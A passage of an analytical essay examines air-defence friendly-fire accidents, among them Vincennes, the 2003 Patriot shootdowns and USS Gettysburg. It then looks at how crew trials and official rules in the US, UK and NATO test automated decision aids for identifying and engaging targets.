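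Senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely, because without the F-14 report the track would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

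Accounts from the frigate USS *Sides*, 33 km away, give some support to Crist's view. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for *Sides*. On *Vincennes*, one officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

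Experience may have made the crew more suspicious. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military. Commercial traffic in the area was heavy, however, with at least 1,775 flights passing through a single control centre in one week that July.

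A fairly simple test could have exposed the IFF problem. Testers could have put a military transponder on the ground at an airfield, flown an airliner out of it and checked which aircraft the operator matched to the transponder's reply. The crew of *Vincennes* had practised amid ordinary air traffic in the Philippines, but missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the ship deployed early. Fogarty recommended that the IFF window follow the selected aircraft, and that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens. He also suggested live missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners and used civilian codes.

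### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three airmen. Patriot's operators must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless they veto it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot used similar logic at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

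In the first shootdown, the software wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the Tornado's IFF, which was the evidence most likely to contradict the classification, had probably failed.

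After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Then a false missile track appeared, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the software would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The first available launcher fired, and the missile hit the F/A-18.

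Hawley has described the software's error in two ways. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the track had no object behind it. On that account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, searched with its seeker and found the F/A-18. Testers could look for misclassification by flying aircraft past the radar, but they would also need the interference to reproduce a false track.

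Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the shootdowns. He was worried about inattentive crews, whose job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley's team found two main causes. Developers had automated every function they could and left operators to supervise the system, a task people do badly. Crews then relied too much on the system, as their training and commanders had encouraged. The Army had also cut training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, although automation had made the job harder to learn. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

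Hawley's explanation is persuasive for the Tornado, but trust alone cannot explain why these two engagements went wrong. American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, and the other nine were successful defences against ballistic missiles. Those crews presumably had similar training and trust in the software. The classification rules, the IFF fault and the interference produced the mistakes, and trust made crews less likely to stop them. Hawley had also warned the Army about such accidents in 1992, so he was partly judging his own prediction.

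The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, also reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software, that units shared too little information about the air picture, and that IFF had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises. According to Armed Forces Journal, the board's report reinforced the laboratory's recommendations for more effective operator control and more proficient crews.

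The board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, so even a very rare error could cause a shootdown. The two mistakes made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is the more useful figure for a commander deciding whether to believe a recommendation to fire. A pilot about to fly past a battery would find it more useful to know that there was only one mistake for every 20,500 friendly missions. If that were the true error rate, a test with 20,000 friendly flights would still have had about a 38% chance of finding no errors.

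Hawley says that operational tests after 1991 produced some of the same kinds of incident, and that the Army did not act on them. After 2003, the Army made several changes, including a "Weapon Safe" setting that requires an operator to consent to each engagement. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the test script.

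### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, and both crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

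The two jets appeared as "unknown" tracks, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing. It is unclear from public accounts whether the crew followed a software suggestion of "missile" or an operator chose that label without one.

The supporting evidence was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent IFF faults, including replies that were out of date, missing or inconsistent with the shared radar picture. Link 16, the data link that carries friendly aircraft positions, had also failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

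The crew believed that IFF and Link 16 were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

This was so dangerous because silence is strong evidence of a missile only when IFF is working. Suppose that 99% of friendly jets reply when it works and that missiles never do. Silence is then 100 times as common among missiles as among friendly jets. If there are 20 friendly jets for every missile, a silent track has about an 83% chance of being a missile. But if IFF is down, every track is silent and the chance is only about 5%. A crew that did not know about the fault would still put the chance at 83%.

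The investigation nevertheless blamed the captain's decision. It found that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. It also found that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Several data points should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

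Poor preparation made these mistakes more likely. *Gettysburg* was the strike group's air defence command ship, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together to find out which procedures did not work.

The Navy's own accounts emphasise different causes. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor integrated training, backup and cohesion, but no equipment faults. However, officers told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, and that ships across the fleet had the IFF problem. The spending is good evidence that the software faults were serious, though it does not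 show how much they contributed to this shootdown.

Testing could probably have revealed both the fault and that the crew did not know about it. At each change of watch, the crew could have checked that a known friendly aircraft's IFF reply and Link 16 position appeared on the right track. This check might still have missed an intermittent fault, so testers should also disable IFF without warning during exercises and measure how long crews take to notice. The display should distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working".

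### Ukraine International Airlines 752 and Port Shuaiba

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident report says the unit had moved and failed to realign its system with north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The departing airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission.

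If a radar's bearings are off by 105 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away appears about 16 km from its real position. If Iran's account is right, the operator may have read the display correctly and still been wrong about the aircraft. Comparing one airliner's radar position with the position it broadcast, before the unit went on duty, would have exposed the error. Canada's government criticised Iran's report for providing too little evidence, so the explanation remains less certain than the one for *Vincennes*.

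On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes an Army report that found neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone. No alarm sounded. About 20 minutes before the attack, a loudspeaker had announced an all-clear, and the soldiers had taken off their protective gear.

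The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent deaths and that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences, but officers told reporters that commanders knew the port lacked defences against drones. Some sworn statements in the Army's report also conflict with its conclusion, according to the Associated Press.

This disagreement affects the lessons for decision aids. If no suitable sensor covered the port, better software for identification or threat ranking would not have helped. If a radar did cover it, buildings may have hidden the drone, or a filter may have discarded its echo, as NORAD's filter probably did with balloons. The public parts of the report do not establish which of these explanations is correct. Flying a similar drone towards the port before the war would have tested the coverage directly and shown how reliable an all-clear there was.

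### Causes that are still uncertain

Early commentary blamed AI for the loss of three American F-15Es to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. Later reports attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If those reports are right, the case is not evidence against AI identification, and improving such software would do little to prevent a similar accident.

The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports US Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because another American aircraft had mistakenly targeted the jet. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16, and the investigation continues. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a wrong label from software, a pilot's misjudgement or an instruction from a controller.

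### How much carries over to learned software

The *Vincennes*, Patriot, *Gettysburg* and flight 752 cases are relevant to machine-learned software because it can receive the same bad inputs, although public accounts do not identify a learned model as the source of the error in any of them. A neural network given an IFF reply from the wrong aircraft, or a bearing that is off by 105 degrees, could wrongly label an aircraft "hostile" with high confidence. A crew would also have the same difficulty noticing a hidden sensor fault.

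Other lessons are harder to apply to neural networks. British investigators examined Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and judged them too broad. A neural network has no such list, so testers would have to vary an aircraft's speed, height and angle of approach to find where the label changes. They could then check whether aircraft returning to base would be classified as missiles.

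Fogarty's team recovered the tracks and many of the operators' actions, but not the actions at the captain's console, because nobody could extract data from that part of the system. If a learned aid were involved, investigators would also need the exact version of the model, its inputs and the output shown on the screen. Without these records, they could not tell whether the model had made a classification error or the crew had misread a correct label.

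### Four explanations

Hawley's explanation, misplaced trust in automation, fits the Tornado best. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because the officer who gave the fatal order did not mean to accept the software's recommendation. On *Vincennes* the officers believed what a colleague said over the data on their consoles. On *Gettysburg* the crew wrongly trusted that IFF was working, but more scepticism about the software's labels might not have corrected that. If "misplaced trust" covers all of these cases, it covers almost any accident in which someone believed something false. A narrower explanation, that crews trust the software's labels too much, is more useful because experiments can test it by measuring how often crews accept a wrong label when contrary evidence is on the screen.

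Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita put more weight on organisation and training. In their comparison, the Army let Patriot's software lead, while the Navy expected Aegis crews to stay in charge and adapt the automation to the situation. This helps explain why Patriot crews did not question the software in 2003.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer overall. *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* were both Aegis ships, and a crew in charge can still act on false information. The two services also had different tasks, since Patriot batteries had to be ready for ballistic missiles that left little time for human decisions. A fair comparison would need both the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked in similar conditions and the number it shot down.

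The *Gettysburg* case supports the broader claim that organisation matters, because the ship had little time to practise with the aircraft it was protecting. High readiness ratings are a poor substitute for such practice. *Vincennes* held the Navy's highest ratings for training and equipment before it deployed, but nobody could tell from them that its crew might lose track of a climbing airliner during a gun battle.

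Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that research on military accidents concentrates too much on how crews use a system after it enters service, and too little on how militaries buy and develop its software. In his view, problems are more likely to survive if developers set the requirements early and get little feedback from users while they can still change the design. Hawley makes a similar complaint about Patriot, whose most realistic tests came after most of the design was settled.

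This explains the displays on *Vincennes* well, since operators who used them near a busy airport could have asked for altitude on the large screens. It also fits the IFF problem on *Gettysburg*, which the Navy worked to correct across the fleet after the shootdown. But feedback helps only if someone acts on it. The Army still used Patriot's automatic mode in 2003, despite Hawley's 1992 warning, reports of near misses from the 1991 war and results from later tests. Flight 752 is a different problem because, if Iran's account is correct, the immediate cause was a missed set-up step, although better software might have warned the operator.

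Bode and Watts see these accidents as part of a longer process in which militaries have gradually automated air defence and come to accept a smaller human role as normal. They argue that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system works, understand the situation and be able to question the system's choice of target. In the F/A-18 case, the officer did not understand the system well enough to realise what his order would do. The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* did not understand the situation, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was poorly placed to question the system's choice of target.

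Their conditions are useful for examining a system, but the claim that humans have steadily lost control is harder to establish. On *Vincennes*, the earliest of these cases, the captain turned the firing key himself after several minutes of human discussion. "Weapon Safe" later moved Patriot back towards human approval. A few accidents over 36 years, in different countries and with different weapons, cannot show a steady loss of control. Showing one would require records of how crews made ordinary engagement decisions in each decade, including decisions not to fire.

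A simulator could separate some of these explanations better than another investigation. Testers could recreate the *Gettysburg* engagement with crews that had trained with the air wing for several weeks and crews that had barely met it, and tell half the crews of each kind that IFF was down. If the warning stopped most crews from firing regardless of their training, fixing the display would be more urgent than improving training. If only the well-practised crews used the warning well, the Navy would need to improve both the display and the training. A trial with ten crews in each of the four groups could reliably detect only large differences, but the investigations cannot measure these effects.

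## Trials with crews

In a trial, testers put trained operators at realistic consoles, have them work with and without the aid, and record what they decide. Testers can recreate the teamwork and time pressure of the accidents above and repeat the same situation with other crews. The best-publicised recent trials mostly report how much faster people worked, which is easy to measure. But a crew can be faster because it has stopped checking the aid's output.

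### What to measure besides speed

The share of tracks on which the crew makes the right decision before the deadline matters more than average decision time. Suppose an aid cuts the average from 20 seconds to 10. The frigate's crew has about 37 seconds, so it decides on a single track in time either way. If three tracks arrive together and the crew takes them one by one, it needs 60 seconds without the aid and 30 with it, so it finishes all three in time only with the aid.

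| Measure | How testers can record it |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Share of tracks decided correctly before the deadline |
| Mistaken engagements | Share of friendly and civilian tracks fired on |
| Missed threats | Share of hostile tracks not engaged in time |
| Workload | Ratings after each run, or performance on a second task |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of deliberately wrong recommendations followed |
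| Performance without the aid | The same measures after testers switch it off |

Mistaken engagements are rare, so a trial full of ordinary airliners will probably record none. That result proves little, because by the 3/n rule 300 tracks without a mistake show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Testers learn more from friendly aircraft that are hard to recognise, such as a jet with a failed transponder returning on an unplanned route.

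Low workload ratings need careful interpretation. They may mean that the aid took over tedious work, or that nobody was checking the aid. Testers can distinguish these explanations by looking at how much wrong advice the crew accepted in the same runs.

Testers can measure how long the crew takes to rebuild the air picture by switching the aid off without warning mid-scenario. To measure lost skill, they also need to run whole scenarios without the aid, before the crew starts using it and again after months of use.

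### Making the comparison fair

Crews differ a lot, so testers should compare each crew's performance with and without the aid. Suppose crews' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the difference between one crew's aided and unaided scores has a standard deviation of 4. Testing eight crews under both conditions then measures the aid's effect as precisely as testing two separate groups of 100 crews, one with the aid and one without.

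The disadvantage of testing the same crews with and without the aid is that they improve with practice. Suppose a task takes a crew 20 minutes the first time, practice saves 4 minutes on the second attempt, and the aid saves 3. If every crew works without the aid first, the time falls from 20 minutes to 13, and the aid appears to save 7. If half the crews start with the aid instead, those crews take 17 minutes with it and then 16 without. The averages across all crews are then 15 minutes with the aid and 18 without, which gives the correct saving of 3 minutes. Balancing the order works less well if using the aid teaches crews something that also helps them without it.

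Each run needs a scenario that the crew has not seen, and the developers shouldn't have seen the test scenarios either. Some scenarios will be harder than others, so testers can use every scenario with the aid for some crews and without it for others.

Trials also need judges to rate the decisions or plans. Judges who know which plans came from software may score those plans too high or too low. To hide the source, testers can put all the plans into one format, remove the times and shuffle them before judging. At least two judges should score each plan separately, because a difference in scores between crews and software means little if the judges' scores for the same plan differ just as much.

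### Planting wrong advice

If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, 100 decisions will contain about two errors on average, with a 13% chance of none. If a crew accepts one of two wrong recommendations, its true rate of accepting them could be from about 1% to 99%. Testers therefore have to plant wrong recommendations to get enough cases. If crews accept 12 of 40 planted errors, and the errors are independent, the true rate is probably between 17% and 47%.

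The 40 errors could be spread across 20 crews, with two among each crew's 100 decisions, so that each crew works with an aid that is right 98% of the time. A crew that saw all 40 in 100 decisions would soon notice that the aid was poor and start checking everything. Testers should report each crew's first error separately, because a crew that catches it may be more careful for the rest of the trial, while in service it might have gone months without an error.

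The planted errors should include both attackers labelled harmless and friends labelled hostile. They should also resemble the aid's real failures, such as swapped tracks. Any crew would catch an absurd error, such as an airliner labelled as a ballistic missile, so using one would overstate the crew's vigilance.

To find out how often crews would have made the same mistake unaided, testers can prepare three versions of each difficult track, with no advice, right advice and wrong advice, and show each crew only one. Suppose the track is a friendly jet with a dead transponder, and crews call it hostile 30% of the time without advice, 10% with right advice and 70% with wrong advice. If the aid is wrong about a share x of such jets, the crews' error rate with the aid is

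10% + 60% × x.

This is below 30% only if x is less than one third. An aid that is wrong about half of these jets would therefore make the crews worse at recognising them, even if it were right 98% of the time overall. These measurements also supply the acceptance and override rates used in the team error model.

Testers can safely make the aid give wrong advice only in a simulator or with weapons disconnected, so they cannot use live firings to measure how crews respond to such advice. Crews should know that the aid can be wrong, as they would in service, but not when or how often the testers have made it wrong.

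### The US Navy's tests after Vincennes

After *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes early simulator tests in which experienced officers made mistakes much like those made on *Vincennes*. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario, whatever new information arrived.

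The researchers built a display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and showed its past movements, so officers no longer had to remember whether it had been climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. The designers deliberately left most of the decision-making to the officers.

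Eight expert teams then tested a prototype in a simulated operations room. Each team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, two with the new display and two with only its usual equipment, for 32 runs in total. The researchers used a Latin square to spread the scenarios and conditions evenly across the running order. Five independent experts had identified the critical tracks.

| Measure | Result with the new display |
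|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Tracks warned, or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The early results matter most, because a team that recognises a critical track sooner has more ways to respond. But the statistical evidence is weak, at least for the spoken exchanges. The test for those exchanges treats the 32 runs as 16 independent pairs (t = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom), although only eight teams took part. With eight independent pairs, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant.

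Scoring was also difficult. Some experts objected to counting warnings and radar illumination as good performance, since a captain who understood the situation might sensibly avoid provoking an aircraft that posed no immediate threat. Testers need to settle such questions before the first run, or they can choose the interpretation that suits the result.

Officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly and neutral aircraft. Their opinions do not measure how often mistaken engagements occurred, and the evaluation also did not measure what the teams did when the display's threat assessment was wrong. Overall, TADMUS is good evidence that a better display can help experienced officers notice threats earlier, but much weaker evidence about whether one would have prevented the *Vincennes* accident.

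Two years later, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998), in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, wrote that designing such systems and training their users still needed significant work. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned the programme's final experiment, which would compare eight six-person teams using ordinary equipment with eight that also had the display and several hours of extra training. The planned measures included threat rankings, teamwork, workload ratings and the tactical action officer's pupil size, which indicates mental effort.

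Comparing the two main groups could show whether the whole package worked, but not how much of any gain came from the display. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. Johnston and colleagues also report that getting observers to agree on their scores was a major challenge. They rewrote the scoring criteria in more detail and trained the observers until they agreed on how to apply them.

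### STARTLE and SYCOIEA against live missiles

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tried two AI decision aids on the destroyer HMS *Dragon* and the frigate HMS *Lancaster* during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland. STARTLE, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and gives operators alerts and recommendations. SYCOIEA, made by CGI, evaluates threats and recommends weapons. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* says the ships tested both aids against a supersonic missile threat.

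Response time matters more in air defence trials than in most others. A missile flying just above the water at twice the speed of sound, about 680 m/s, would cover the 26 km from the example frigate's radar horizon to the ship in 38 seconds. Forming a firm track could take 12 of those seconds. Saving even five seconds with an aid could determine whether the ship had time to fire.

The published results are impressions and don't include times, error rates or the number of missiles. In the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), Leading Seaman Sean Brooks says he identified missile threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The article also says the software lets teams identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could.

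A live exercise realistically tests whether software can work with a ship's radar and combat system, but it is a poor test of false alarms because everyone on a missile range expects missiles. An aid that raised an alarm at every fast, low object might do very well there but raise false alarms near a busy airport.

Scott (2021), in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, reports that the British defence laboratory Dstl used the exercise to assess the software's performance and benefit, and to collect live data for refining it. Collecting the data may have been more valuable than the assessment. Testers could replay recordings of that data in a simulator to crews with and without the aids, and add airliners and deliberate errors that would be unsafe on a live range.

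### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more striking figures from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from private companies, write AI tools, and military battle managers try them out. The tasks cover air battle management in general, including planning strikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. They are relevant to air defence mainly because they involve choosing weapons.

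In the first round, in 2025, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force reported that the tools made decisions seven times faster than people, with about as many errors. Because the scenario with AI came second, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice, though practice probably doesn't explain all of it.

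DASH 2, in July 2025, was about matching weapons to targets, in a scenario that DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes as broadly offensive. The software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while crews took 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the experiment, said some of the software's options were unworkable. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day, a mistake a crew could easily overlook.

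The speed gain depends on what is counted. The software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) gives the 400-fold figure, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times faster. None of these figures measures how long a crew takes to reach a plan it has checked.

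Suppose that 70% of the options are workable, that checking one takes a minute, and that the crew always notices a bad one. Checking all ten takes 10 minutes, only about 1.6 times faster than the crew's 16 minutes. If the crew stops at the first workable option, it needs about a minute and a half on average, roughly ten times faster. The ranking of the options may therefore matter more than how many the software can generate.

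The 70% figure was measured for one company's tool. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that changing one algorithm would have raised it to more than 90%. That prediction is based on problems the developers had already seen, and it could only be tested on new ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could check.

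The developers had also watched the crews work, and a DefenseScoop reporter saw developers sitting beside the battle managers and improving their tools between runs. This was a sensible way to write software in two weeks, but it meant that the final comparison favoured tools built around the kind of problem in the test.

### The 97% and the 48%

The best tool did much better in DASH 3, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of its plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the crews' plans. The crews took about 19 minutes, while AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

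This comparison sets the best tool's 97% against a 48% that describes human performance in general. Picking the best result exaggerates quality even when all the tools are equally good. Seven teams took part. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80% and testers judged 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 90% through luck alone. A fair comparison would either set the average tool against the average crew or test the winning tool again on new problems.

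Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several other reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund himself. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews had to use unfamiliar, unclassified data instead of real data. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the developers of the winning tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text for it. The time this took should count as part of the software's planning time.

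The simulation largely left out weather, although the organisers added some effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. The 97% is therefore little evidence that developers had fixed mistakes like the infrared weapon in cloud. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. If the judges knew, or had helped to develop the tools, both percentages could be biased.

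Luck and selection are unlikely to explain all of the 49-percentage-point gap, and software that stores every weapon's range and success rate has a real advantage over a tired crew with 20 new pages to learn. But the result also raises a problem for human oversight, because a crew whose own plans work only about half the time may be poor at spotting the 3% of the software's plans that do not work. DASH 3 compared the quality of plans, and the published figures do not show which plans the crews would have accepted.

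First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and said they had increased her trust in it. A planner with an hour can finish an incomplete plan, but an air defence crew with 37 seconds probably can't, so the same software could help with planning and be dangerous in air defence. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

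### Later rounds

An Air Force experiment in November 2025 addressed some of the gaps in DASH 3. It tested tools closer to operational use and included bad weather, closed air bases and weapon shortages, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*. However, participants used the same scenario throughout, so practice may again have improved their performance.

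In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended options for dealing with a target, another ranked the weapons and a third built the full plan. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, calls connecting software from different companies a breakthrough. Connecting tools also gives errors more chances to build up. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Testers should therefore score the final plan as well as each tool.

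Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. But the team had also had a week of practice. The operators also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers seated behind them, so the evaluation was not blind. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the data analysis was still under way, but early trends showed much faster decisions.

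*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes another DASH round, held in July 2026, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated plans. This time software compared runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, and Air Force researchers analysed the operators' workload. The researchers concluded that a well-designed combination of people and software can free up an operator's attention. Henley gives no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the operators used that attention to catch mistakes.

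Developers and operators saw the measurements immediately after each run. This helps them improve a tool quickly, but it also lets each run influence the next. An operational test of an air defence command system, such as the American IBCS, would need a fixed version of the software, crews from ordinary units and no developers beside them. The tracks would have to include friendly and civilian aircraft, because a count of workable plans does not measure which aircraft the crew would have shot down.

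## The evidence required before operational use

Trials can measure how well crews work with an aid, but someone must still decide whether the results justify using it on a ship or in an air defence battery. Official rules list the kinds of evidence this decision requires but rarely set a pass mark. Some cover only weapons, so it is debatable whether they apply to software that only gives advice.

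### Whether the rules cover an aid that does not fire

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those whose software identifies potential targets, points them out to the operator or ranks them. An aid built into Patriot or Aegis therefore falls under the directive even if a human makes every decision.

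It is less clear whether the directive covers a separate aid. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a company could argue that a ranking program running on a separate computer is exempt. Yet bad advice from either kind of aid could lead a crew to fire on an airliner.

The directive requires verification, validation and realistic operational tests against adversaries who adapt. Displays must give operators clear feedback on the system's status, which should include whether IFF is working. These requirements apply however the military buys the system.

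Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Most air defence systems probably don't, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous weapons that defend ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In an emergency, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but this waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

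The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text as the department's directive.

The revision could settle how separate aids are treated. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that involve targeting recommendations. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes that "autonomous weapon system" should include the software that commands weapons. But its definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without a human, so it would still exclude an aid that only recommends. It would be simpler to treat any software that identifies or ranks targets for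 a weapon as part of that weapon system, wherever it runs.

Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require records of target selection and create a repository of failures and near misses. When Liang wrote that summer, it was uncertain whether the draft would pass.

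A second American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers advisory software more clearly because its definition of AI includes systems that make recommendations. It applies to the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, with some examples unlike the training data. They must also examine whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Each programme sets its own required error rates, and the manual does not specifically require testers to measure how often crews accept wrong advice.

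The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It would therefore not cover a large language model that assigned interceptors, like the one in the German simulation described earlier, although the department's general rules on operational testing would still apply. The manual probably does not cover an aid built from hand-written rules either, because it describes AI-enabled systems as deriving their logic from training data.

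Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision aids as well as weapons. It puts into practice the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and human understanding of the system, and makes named senior officers responsible for following them. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also cover AI in general and call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for air defence aids.

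The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper that describes itself as "food for thought". Its authors include employees of Thales and MBDA, which sell air defence systems. It recommends relying more on runtime assurance, meaning checks on a system while it is in use. This makes sense for faults that appear only after fielding, such as a failed IFF feed, but a check during an engagement can use some of the seconds the crew needs to decide.

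### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

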